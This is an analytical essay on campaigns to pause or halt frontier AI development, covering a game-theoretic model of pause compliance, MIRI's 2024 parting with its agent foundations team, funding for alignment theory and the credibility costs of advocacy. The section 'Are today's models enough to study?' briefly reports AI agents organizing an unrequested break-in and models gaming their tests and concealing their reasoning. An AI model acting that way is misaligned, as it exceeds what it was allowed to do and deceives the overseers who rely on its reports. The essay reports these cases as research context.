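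Belrose treats the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they developed theories, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments. MIRI led much of the theoretical work and has since admitted failure. Belrose adds that many people now consider Stuart Russell's research on "assistance games", begun in 2016, mostly irrelevant to modern systems. She expected a real pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

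The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers before 2020 had no capable models, whereas in a halt they would keep every model that existed when it began. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that the failure of MIRI's approach doesn't show that its replacement will succeed. Theory might have had a small chance of working and failed, while current methods have no chance against a superintelligence.

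Belrose also worries about what would happen when a pause ended. If the price-performance of AI chips doubles every two and a half years, it would improve 16-fold over a ten-year pause. Developers could then exploit that improvement all at once, and the sudden jump in capability would leave them little time to find and fix mistakes. MIRI's plan for a single cautious project would avoid the jump, but only if governments resisted pressure to lift every restriction at the same time.

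*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a more general form of the argument about research. Alignment might depend on progress in frontier AI, because results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI down also slows alignment research, and the extra time is worth little.

They answer that many of the dangers aren't technical. A better model won't by itself keep AI away from malicious people or produce an agreement that prevents a war over who builds it first, and democracies need time to legislate. They also argue that safety research needs developers to be able to stop. They borrow a simple framework from Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the most capable system stays within the range its developer can handle. Much of safety research consists of tests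 that warn developers when they are about to leave that range, and a warning is of little use to a developer who can't stop. And if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The last point is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that a halt would be better than slow progress. Slow progress gives researchers more time with every generation of AI systems, while a halt lets them study one generation for as long as they like but prevents them from learning from the next.

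### Are today's models enough to study?

Belrose's objection is much weaker than it was in 2023, because a halt would now leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's agents have organized a break-in that nobody asked for, and models also game their tests and conceal their reasoning, so researchers would have many failures to correct during a halt. Amodei, who saw little point in a pause in 2023, now wants extra time to learn from current models.

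MIRI's draft would allow researchers to keep testing existing models and reading their internal activity. But training experiments above 10²² operations could use only listed techniques, so the technical body would have to approve a new way of training safer models before anyone could try it at scale. Belrose predicted that a pause would subject safety research to government approval and slow it down, as she thinks the US Food and Drug Administration slows medicine. A treaty meant to gain time for alignment would need a quick way to approve these training experiments.

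More capable models also make a halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. OpenAI's measurements of its own agents suggest that AI is getting closer to this point. A later halt would give researchers better models to study but require more intrusive monitoring.

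Researchers can't learn directly from any of these models how to oversee something much smarter than humans. The forum commenter random developer thinks the value of a pause depends on whether alignment work on one model transfers to the next. If it doesn't, random developer expects disaster with or without a pause. Further development would provide evidence about stronger systems only by creating them. A halt would at least let people create them later, with whatever they have learned in the meantime.

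### How long could a pause hold?

A decades-long halt requires rivals to keep complying throughout. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a mutual pause, suggests that compliance gets harder to sustain every month.

Gan models a race in which one country leads another by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which initially account for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan also models a pause by both countries in which either can secretly resume. He assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats from the start, 8.6 months if it begins after one year and 5.7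 months if it begins after two. The longer the pause has lasted, the less time the leader has to detect the secret programme and respond.

In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, and the rival has w months to respond, the cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

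m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w

Cooperating raises each country's payoff by 1.5 compared with racing, and each unit of monitoring lowers it by 27, so neither country will accept a monitoring level m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum m needed to deter cheating reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when w has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, each country would be better off racing than cooperating with enough monitoring to deter cheating.

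Safety research can extend this period. In the baseline, the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's normal rate. Gan supposes instead that both countries commit to the same safety research and that inspectors verify it. In the simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk under cooperation in the example. The payoff from complying rises to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the pause holds about six and a half months longer.

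| Version of the example | Last month in which both countries gain by cooperating |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| One month needed to restart development | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |
| Follower six months behind but equal in computing power | Never |

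Gan presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates, and some of the assumptions make the pause look easier to sustain than MIRI's would be. Monitoring just strong enough to deter a follower catches a secret programme in time in only 32% of cases, whereas Scher and colleagues want a treaty under which nobody breaks out even once. But their treaty would put new chips in monitored facilities, so a cheat could not easily use the growth in computing power that drives Gan's clock. The clock would stop if the supply of chips available for cheating stopped growing.

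The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a pause reduces risk without research. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses alone for a year and uses the freed computing power to serve customers, the chance falls to 71%. If it uses that computing power for safety research instead, the chance falls to 29%. The pause therefore reduces the risk by 51 percentage points with research, more than five times the 9-point reduction without it.

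These figures depend largely on Gan's assumptions about research. Gan assumes that a year of research at the normal rate removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability, and that research is equally productive whichever models researchers have. Belrose disputes the second assumption. Gan's equations allow safety research to become more or less productive as capability changes, but the calibration keeps its productivity constant. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year mutual pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79% instead of 7%.

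In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, a sceptic called antra, who contributes to a group called Anima Labs, calls doing the science during a pause a "pipe dream". Antra doubts that governments could prevent covert training for more than three or four years, because a country can benefit from AI in secret, whereas weapons of mass destruction deter only when others know about them. Antra also expects politics to make a pause virtually impossible to lift, and thinks rational actors would foresee this. The post's author advocated a pause before talking with antra and came away warier, though still hopeful about a slowdown planned carefully in advance. Some of their disagreement is about values, since antra sees worth in futures where humans lose power but diverse minds survive.

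### What is the extra time for?

Anthropic wanted the option of a pause so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up with AI, according to the statement that MIRI passed on to its supporters. MIRI's own plans for using a pause are less definite, and its decision to part with its agent foundations team in 2024 led people to ask about those plans.

MIRI had considered making the team an independent group under its legal and financial sponsorship, but decided against it. This surprised a critic on the forum, who wrote that the benefit of a pause comes from using the extra time for something in particular, so an organization that wants a pause should want to sponsor research on the problems that remain. This would apply even if the plan was to wait for genetically enhanced "superbabies" to solve alignment, because they would need as much earlier work as possible to build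 on.

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI but was giving his own view, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. He thought agent foundations research did more good than harm, but said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope for it to keep supporting it. He said MIRI mainly aimed to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation, in case someone came up with a better idea. He added that MIRI was also open to alignment projects, whether they would pay off with a pause or without one. Another commenter asked what those projects might be, and guessed that MIRI would be doing different things if it had a good answer.

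Bensinger's reply is fair about agent foundations, since a pause would not make an unpromising research programme promising. But the case for campaigning depends on people making good use of a halt, and an organization that can find little alignment research worth sponsoring now should be less confident that the field will find some later. MIRI can answer that a halt would bring more researchers and remove the deadline, which is plausible if the halt is long. Another participant similarly argued that putting everything into a pause and nothing into alignment makes sense only if the pause will be nearly complete and indefinite.

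Soares and Yudkowsky would use a halt differently, because they want enhanced humans to do the work eventually. Barnett and Scher also list enhancing human intelligence and whole brain emulation (simulating a human brain in software) as things to explore during a halt. People enhanced as embryos would need about two decades to grow up, so this version of the plan requires a halt many times longer than any in Gan's example. Enhancing humans might not avoid the alignment problem. One commenter pointed out that humans often treat less intelligent people and animals with contempt, and hoped that geneticists would look for altruism as well as intelligence.

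This plan needs preparation too. A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 announcement argued that people should start building a field for brain emulation now rather than wait for a pause, even if campaigning is more urgent. But alignment organizations have no obvious advantage in neuroscience or genetics. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, MIRI gave up little of the research that would add most to a halt's value.

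PauseAI is wary of technical work for other reasons. At a 2026 conference in Washington, PauseAI US, which is largely separate from the international group, told volunteers that it "cautiously" supports some technical safety work. A participant from MIRI, writing in a personal capacity, understood the concern to be that some supposed safety work really advances capabilities, and that some depends so heavily on AI companies for computing power and models that the companies can capture it.

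One reader called this caution insane. The reader argued that individuals cannot stop AI by avoiding alignment research for fear of advancing capabilities, because many developers see no danger and cheaper hardware helps them every year. Only an international agreement could stop it, the reader said, so until then people should do anything that might advance alignment. The participant replied that they supported many kinds of alignment work, and that interpretability was probably worth its side effects, but that automating AI research was not. Another commenter defended PauseAI's wording, arguing that capabilities were too far ahead for alignment to catch up, even with much more money.

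PauseAI's concern is stronger before a halt than during one, because today a company can quickly turn a discovery that helps both safety and capabilities into a stronger model. Under MIRI's treaty, the company could not legally train that model, although someone might still break the treaty and train it. Some research that is too risky now could therefore become worth doing during a halt, and campaigners would need the goodwill of the people able to do it.

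### When does a halt depend on research?

Suppose superintelligence would arrive in five years without a halt. If 10–20% of the work on alignment is done, as guessed earlier, and the field keeps doubling every three years, researchers need another seven to ten years. A halt of two to five years would cover the difference if they stayed as productive as before. Nearly all the value of the halt would then come from research, which would have to be under way when the halt began, because two years is too short to rebuild a field.

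If Soares is right that some lines of work take 25 years, the halt would have to last about 20. That would leave time to train new people after the halt began, so an alignment organization could reasonably campaign first, as long as somebody preserved what the field already knew. But a halt that long is the hardest to obtain and enforce.

Some benefits of a halt don't depend on alignment research. Governments could prepare for unemployment and misuse, and people would have more years to live. Random developer does not expect a halt to prevent an eventual loss of control, but would still prefer a disaster in ten years to one now. For eight billion people, a ten-year delay would mean 80 billion more years of life.

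The sum leaves out what people would lose if superintelligence was going to turn out well. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, which an idle halt does not change, and let v be the value of a year with aligned superintelligence compared with an ordinary year. For each person, a year of delay gains p and loses (1 − p)(v − 1), so it is worth having when

v < 1/(1 − p)

The pessimist in the earlier comparison put the chance of catastrophe without a halt at 90%, and should accept a delay that doesn't improve the odds of survival unless life with superintelligence would be more than ten times as good as life now. The optimist put the chance at 30%, and should refuse such a delay if life with superintelligence would be more than about 1.4 times as good. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future would give little weight to gaining or losing ten years, and would want a halt only if something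 done during it improved the odds of survival.

MIRI's willingness to decide later how to use a halt is therefore consistent with how likely it thinks extinction is. An organization that puts the risk nearer 10% can't rely on the value of delay alone, so it has much more reason to make sure research will continue before it campaigns for more time.

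## Who continues the research that an organization gives up?

An organization that wants research to continue while it campaigns has to keep some researchers or rely on somebody else to pay them. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024, before all its members had found other funding. One objection to MIRI's change of strategy is that very few of the people who could lobby a legislature could do this kind of theory, so the work may end when its best-known employer stops supporting it.

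### What agent foundations studies

*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* defines the field roughly as conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. One recurring difficulty is that textbook models of decisions usually put the decision maker outside the world it acts on. A real AI runs on a computer that it could damage, copy or reprogram, so it has to reason about a world that includes itself.

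Abram Demski, who was on MIRI's team, works mainly on "tiling agents". In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) describes this as the question of when an agent that can modify itself will keep certain properties, such as those that make it safe. More broadly, he asks when one intelligence can trust another. Copying is easy, but the agent has to trust a system at least as intelligent as itself. It cannot predict that system's behaviour in detail, so it has to rely on general principles.

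Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. Checking each of the successor's future actions in advance would defeat the purpose of building it. The AI would rather prove one general statement, that whenever the axioms prove an action safe, the action really is safe. If S stands for "this action is safe" and □S for "the axioms prove S", it needs

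□S → S

for every action. This looks harmless, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. If a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic proves □S → S, it also proves S. The AI can therefore get the assurance only for actions it can already prove safe one at a time. If it could get the assurance for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

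The AI could add an axiom stating that whatever the original axioms prove is true. It could then approve a successor that uses only the original axioms, but that successor could not approve another one like itself. With three layers of extra axioms, the AI can start a chain of only three successors, each with weaker axioms than the one before.

In 2016 MIRI researchers found a partial way around this with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proof. A reasoner using it can come to trust its own later judgments, but the method is far too slow for practical use. Demski has since worked on making the problem more realistic. Demski (2026) writes in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that his first paper after leaving MIRI treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known and certain effects. The next paper allowed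 any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. For example, an AI that starts a large job on its own server might crash itself without intending to change its code.

Companies now want AI systems to help build their successors, so when to trust a successor has become a practical question. Theorems about agents that prove their actions are safe before acting may not apply to today's language models, which don't do this. Foundational researchers hope that what they learn from the idealized case will carry over, but so far they have little evidence that it does.

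### Why few people pay for it

A company that sells AI models gains little from a theorem about an idealized agent, because its rivals can read it for free and it may take years to find out whether the result matters. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 to work on alignment theory, thinks safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. It decided against joining a company partly because researchers who go there to try something different struggle to avoid being drawn into urgent work.

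Charitable funders have a similar problem. AFFINE, which runs seminars on the foundations of alignment, argues that money and status go to work that outsiders can easily assess, and that most training programmes require results within months. In a field that hasn't settled its basic concepts, the only reliable way to produce something that fast is to adopt somebody's concepts prematurely and work within them. AFFINE needs donations for the opposite approach, so it has an interest in this argument, but the staffing figures fit. The Shallow Review, a catalogue of technical AI safety work in 2025, lists these agendas among many others:

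| Agenda | Papers listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (separating a model's internal activity into concepts) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 33 | 100–200 |
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate |
| Natural abstractions (how different minds arrive at shared concepts) | 10 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents that learn) | 6 | 3 |
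| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 |

The first two agendas, both in interpretability, have 77 papers between them, while the four theoretical ones have 30. Low staffing doesn't mean that an extra theorist would do much good, since funders may have looked at the work and found it unpromising. Some researchers also make it harder to raise money for the field. One has argued that agent foundations should try to understand agents for their own sake, and not directly address how to make AI beneficial. That may be a sensible way to do basic science, but it gives a donor who expects superintelligence by 2030 little reason to fund the work.

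### The parting of 2024

Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the agent foundations team and championed it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they increasingly doubted that the team's work would produce significant results in time. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's leaders had also considered sponsoring an independent group and giving the team a different focus.

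In August, Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year, first to the discussions that led to the decision and then to grant applications and a job search. He set up a page on Patreon, where supporters pledge monthly payments. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level, then $50 a month, to earn a salary. Someone promptly signed up for a new $500 level, but that still left him far short.

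One supporter of the team initially thought MIRI was making a very bad mistake and drafted an open letter against it. The supporter wanted the researchers to be ready for a period when AI could assist their work. After talking with the team, the supporter came to prefer a separate institution, with its own funding and agenda, to a place inside an organization that had lost hope in the work, and spent several weeks trying to arrange one. But the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so the most likely result was an umbrella organization for individual researchers.

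Companies have dropped alignment teams too. The same newsletter reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, launched the year before to solve alignment within four years. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said it had struggled to get enough computing power. He now leads alignment work at Anthropic. He could move there because several companies want people with his skills, whereas far fewer organizations would hire a specialist in tiling agents.

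### Where the work went

By January 2026, Demski had found funding to continue the research in 2025 and 2026, and was looking for more for 2027. He had also run a project with four trainees, two of whom became his co-authors. His main hope for the research is "condensation", a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. Demski thinks it may help to define agency and alignment in a way that still works when an AI's picture of the world changes.

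Other people work on related theory. Philanthropies and two British government bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the AI Security Institute, have funded Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Dellago announced AIXI Labs, a new organization named after a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Its founders want to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence threatens human survival while they develop ways to reduce the danger. Campaigners could use a stronger case even if the founders never found a way to reduce the danger.

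Iliad has also held conferences on the mathematics of alignment since 2024 and planned for 150 to 200 people at this August's event in Berkeley. In March it organized *Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, a five-day meeting for about 35 people and the third in its series. According to Gietelink Oldenziel, Iliad is starting three more groups of fellows before the end of the year because AI timelines are short and it has enough good applicants.

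AFFINE held its first month-long seminar this year, in the Czech Republic. Demski, Kosoy and Richard Ngo were among the mentors for about thirty participants, who spent much of the time at whiteboards. Participants did not have to produce papers, but at first many of them didn't believe this and kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. They gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it. That rating is better evidence that they enjoyed the seminar than that it will lead to useful research.

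AFFINE's finances are precarious. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records a $79,000 grant in 2025 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for one of AFFINE's projects. After the seminar, AFFINE asked for money to prepare the next one, scheduled for January. It proposed to pay its three organizers the minimum wage for two months. Manifund, a website for funding such projects, shows a $10,000 donation.

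Resolution received a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Its founders come from Timaeus, a research nonprofit, and from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and they hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The British government has also become a substantial funder. AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project together with £12 million in new funding, which brought the total to £27 million.

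These sums show that large funders will now pay for alignment theory, but most of the money isn't for the kind MIRI gave up. Game theory is one of five areas that interest Resolution, and agent foundations is one of three subjects it names within game theory. Even a twentieth of Resolution's grant would be $8 million, slightly more than MIRI spent in total in any year from 2019 to 2023, but Resolution hasn't promised the subject any particular share. Resolution also wants to influence, within about two to three years, how companies train the most capable models. It expects to take ideas from long-term agendas, including agent foundations, and apply them to existing language models. Someone working on Löb's theorem might get a job there, but would probably have to show how the work relates to neural networks.

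Resolution did not grow out of MIRI, so it can't be credited to MIRI's departure from the field. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes how Timaeus began with small grants. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 and a further $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, then merged into Resolution the following June. If a fifth of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, is credited to Timaeus, its first donors made a 53-fold return. However, that return measures funding rather than progress on alignment, and Timaeus was chosen as an example after it had already succeeded. The case still suggests that a few hundred thousand dollars can keep a theoretical group going until larger funders take an interest.

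### Did the research suffer?

No one has compared the former team's output before and after it left MIRI, and counting papers would be misleading because MIRI kept much of its research private. Leaving probably improved Demski's research in this respect, since he now publishes more openly. He thinks secrecy slowed the work considerably by cutting researchers off from feedback, and it was never clear to him what would happen if MIRI's private research produced something good enough.

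The evidence suggests that the research has changed in kind rather than collapsed. Researchers publish more and are spread over more groups, and the best-funded theoretical work is more closely tied to neural networks. Foundational work of the older kind continues on a small scale, and some of its researchers raise money only a year or two at a time.

A commenter on MIRI's newsletter expected the split to help both sides. MIRI could take more controversial positions without harming the researchers, and the researchers could apply to funders who disliked MIRI's politics. This is plausible, especially in Britain, where the government has refused to support a ban on superintelligence but pays for alignment theory. It might have hesitated to fund the same research at an organization campaigning against its policy. But Kosoy's agenda already had its own identity, so the grants it received don't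 show what the former MIRI team gained by separating.

The clearest loss was time, much of half a year in Demski's case. Campaigning did not have to cause this interruption. In January 2024 MIRI still planned to continue its alignment research programmes alongside the new policy work. An organization that no longer believes in a line of research could pay its researchers for another six or twelve months while they look for somewhere else to continue it, and announce the decision early enough for funders to respond. That would delay some campaigning, but the delay would be a small loss compared with having to rebuild a team that had scattered.

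### Does campaigning put people off research?

A more serious criticism is that MIRI's example discourages people it never employed from doing technical research. A forum commenter on the January 2024 announcement noticed that many of the approving replies came from people who had no political power but might have helped solve the technical problem. The commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little influence but would succeed at "dissuading people from doing technical research".

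The earlier comparison between the pessimist and the optimist gives some idea of how large this effect would have to be. For the pessimist, a year of campaigning was worth 0.0005 and a year of research 0.00024. Campaigning loses its advantage if each year of it also removes about 1.1 years of research elsewhere, since

0.0005 − 1.1 × 0.00024 ≈ 0.00024

This assumes that the discouraged people do nothing useful instead. If they take up campaigning and are as good at it, the pessimist should see that as a gain. The commenter's objection is strongest when the people who leave are unusually good researchers and poor campaigners, or when they give up on the problem altogether. Discouraging researchers would also do less harm if MIRI were right that their research had no chance of succeeding in time.

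MIRI's pessimism doesn't seem to have discouraged the field as a whole. By the estimate cited earlier, the number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, and MIRI announced its new strategy in the middle of that period. But most of the new researchers may do experiments rather than theory, and the field might have grown faster without MIRI's pessimism. People who decided against theoretical work are also hard to count, because they never apply to Iliad or AFFINE.

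At least one person, Gretta Duleba, has moved in the opposite direction, from campaigning for a halt to technical research. As MIRI's communications manager, she wrote its 2024 case for shutting down frontier AI development. She has since left MIRI on good terms. Duleba (2026) reports in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that she has focused full-time on technical alignment research since 1 January. She is working with John Wentworth on natural abstractions. She has said elsewhere that the world needs both kinds of work, because people will not want to halt AI research forever.

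Some of AFFINE's participants had made the choice the commenter feared. They did, or wanted to do, governance or communications work to give researchers more time. The organizers first saw their presence at a theory seminar as a flaw, but later decided to invite such people deliberately. These participants reported that the seminar had been much more useful to them than governance events. AFFINE thinks campaigners who understand how unsettled the field is will be harder to sway when a company announces a minor technical advance. If so, campaigners have their own reason to want foundational research to continue.

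### When AI can prove the theorems

MIRI made its decision before AI could settle famous conjectures. Much of agent foundations is mathematics, so AI's mathematical ability could make the field's human researchers unnecessary or make the best of them much more productive.

Who continues the research depends on which part of the work AI takes over. This year an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in a plane that had been stated precisely since 1946. By contrast, nobody has yet written down a statement whose proof would settle whether a superintelligence is aligned. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think current models are clearly worse than the best human researchers at deciding which theorems to prove. AFFINE expects AI to improve fastest at problems with clear answers,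 because those are easier to reward in training, and concludes that progress will come to depend on people who can find the right questions.

Demski's experience supports this to some extent. He told AFFINE that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point for him, and that he now felt he could "keep going and keep making progress". If AI takes over the proofs and calculations, each person who asks good questions becomes more valuable, at least until AI can ask them too. The supporter who drafted the open letter in 2024 had this kind of period in mind. There is less reason now than there was then to accept MIRI's judgment that the work was too slow.

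AI can also produce plausible nonsense faster than anyone can check it, and the checking still needs experienced people. AFFINE points out that it is very difficult to evaluate intellectual work that you couldn't have done yourself. Resolution plans to test ideas with both theory and experiments, reasoning that a false result is less likely to pass both. Its founders are still not confident that automated research will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against them.

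Experienced theorists take a long time to train. Duleba has a strong background in computer science, but she has spent most of this year studying, and a few hours of explanation from Wentworth give her about a week's work. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that recruiting experienced researchers may leave newcomers with fewer opportunities. AFFINE, Iliad and mentors such as Demski are trying to fill that gap with much less money. An organization that still employs experienced theorists would struggle to replace them before 2028, so it has a stronger reason to keep them than MIRI had in 2024, even if it hires new people to campaign.

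## Does calling for a halt cost an organization its credibility?

An organization can keep its theorists and also hire campaigners, but the campaigning may make people trust the theorists less. Alignment organizations depend on trust more than most campaigners do. Few legislators can check a claim about how a neural network acquires goals, so they have to decide whether to believe the person making it.

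Critics of halt advocacy often fail to distinguish three possible losses. The organization might lose standing with AI researchers, lose standing with officials and the public, or harm other people who work on AI safety and never asked for a halt. One loss can occur without the others, since a group that engineers find embarrassing can still be popular with voters.

### Standing with AI researchers

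In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, described two ways the AI safety community might develop. In the scenario he preferred, it becomes the community that knows most about the newest models. Talented young researchers join because it is the best place to talk about how the models work, and they pick up the main ideas about alignment along the way. When the public eventually demands regulation, governments can hire from a large pool of competent people with reasonable views of the risk.

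In the other scenario, AI safety comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of the most competent. Some members exaggerate the dangers of current models to win support, and dismiss anyone who isn't depressed as unserious. They obstruct useful alignment research because it might also advance capabilities, and the laws they win are full of loopholes because nobody worked out the details. Ngo thought campaigning for a pause could push the community in this direction, and someone had already called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler".

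Ngo admitted that both scenarios were caricatures. One commenter reversed them, imagining researchers who make progress too slowly and draw more talent into capabilities work, and activists who build a broad coalition and win national laws and huge research budgets. Ngo replied that activists had helped get money for renewable energy, but that alignment research is harder to speed up with money because progress is harder to measure and funding is less of a constraint. If so, a successful campaign might not make up for the loss of a culture in which people enjoy the research and try to see the situation clearly. Another commenter pointed to Ngo's employer and recalled that their own opinion of advertising had improved after they joined Google and declined after they left.

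A more direct test is MIRI's best-known piece of campaigning, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic risk for that audience, but he was much less impressed by the overall argument. He largely accepts that superintelligence built with current techniques in a world like today's would be disastrous. However, he argues that it may arrive after years of living with powerful but weaker AI, when researchers have seen many more systems misbehave and have better tools. The book's conclusion depends on none of this changing the outcome, and he found almost no argument for that.

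Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares often fail to persuade informed audiences, partly because of such gaps and partly because they know little about experimental machine learning. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found their book less coherent than their earlier writing. She also objected that their conclusions had not changed since they imagined AI would be coded by hand, although today's systems learn from human text.

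Aaron Scher of MIRI, lead author of its draft treaty, replied to Shlegeris that the book could hardly rebut detailed plans for automating alignment that nobody had published. Scher compared alignment today to alchemy, and considered it a wild hope that AI assistance would take the field from there to the equivalent of a successful first moon landing in about three years. Another MIRI employee answered Collier that MIRI's case had never depended on how engineers build AI. The employee argued that any system capable enough to do what people want would be very hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody designed its inner workings. A reader then complained that this defended a milder claim than the book's, since AI could be hard to make safe without being nearly certain to kill everyone.

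These critics mostly object to MIRI's confidence, and would object to it even if MIRI had published the same arguments as a research agenda. Shlegeris wrote that he would fully support a weaker case: survival is uncertain, companies should have to show that the risk of extinction is extremely low, and they are not on course to do so. An organization that argued for a halt from those premises would probably lose less respect among specialists than MIRI has, though it might also attract less attention.

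AI researchers have not united against a halt. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post from 2025, divides the community into people who want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first, safely, and people who don't want anyone to race. With this kind of split, a halt campaigner could have both opponents and supporters in the same workplace. OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees later endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill by name.

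### Would companies work on looking good?

Another participant in the 2023 debate agreed that a pause could be valuable but opposed a public campaign for one, preferring a conditional pause. A company would have to stop once tests showed that its model had dangerous abilities, for example if it could reliably complete most of the steps needed to copy itself and operate on its own. The company could continue only after showing that the danger would not arise. People who reject an immediate ban might accept such a rule, and researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause came.

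The case against a public campaign starts with the claim that little of any message reaches the public. "Pause AI" is much easier to get across than a threshold for self-copying. If millions of people pressure AI companies, the companies have a strong reason to do safety work that the public can recognize. The best alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so companies may neglect it. In the extreme case, they replace their safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff.

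If the public turned against training on human feedback, governments might also be tempted to regulate the method heavily, and companies might turn to AI that improves itself, which the participant expected to be much worse for safety. The participant believed that the best alignment work happened inside the leading companies, so the effect on those companies was enough to decide the participant's view.

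This argument does not apply to much of an alignment organization's campaigning. The same participant thought that directly persuading policymakers and AI researchers was good and already working, and conceded that public pressure has the huge advantage of getting more done. A commenter added that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for a dangerous model before starting will be too late.

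Companies' behavior in 2026 partly fits the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and, by Mowshowitz's account, have not fully given it, as one would expect of companies that wanted credit for openness while giving up little. But OpenAI also expanded its safety and alignment work this year, so public relations staff have not replaced its researchers. It had disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, when it faced far less public alarm, so keeping the public quiet doesn't protect alignment research either.

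### Standing with officials and the public

When the blogger Scott Alexander was giving out grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with more polished staff or more famous supporters. MIRI answered "moral clarity". As Alexander (2025) explains in *Book Review*, moderates think careful language keeps universities, companies and governments willing to talk to them. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and may respond to a plain one. Each side sincerely holds its position and also believes it is better publicity.

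Simple campaign messages leave out qualifications. In 2023 Holly Elmore, who organizes protests for a pause, discussed this with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* records Miles's worry that it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. His own protest sign read "Careful Now". Elmore replied that people who see "Pause AI" on a sign understand it more broadly to mean that AI is dangerous and that something can be done about it. Miles ended up convinced that pausing would be better than not pausing, but was still unsure whether campaigning for a pause would improve the world.

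Landau-Taylor (2025) is harsher, arguing in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in *Palladium*, that people who warned about superintelligence have for years mainly convinced others that it was possible and immensely powerful, rather than dangerous. DeepMind's founder met its first investor, Peter Thiel, at an event held by the institute that became MIRI, and Yudkowsky's arguments inspired OpenAI's founding team. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might speed up AI. Both agreed that it plausibly might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. He expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did, by developing the technology themselves, probably for military use.

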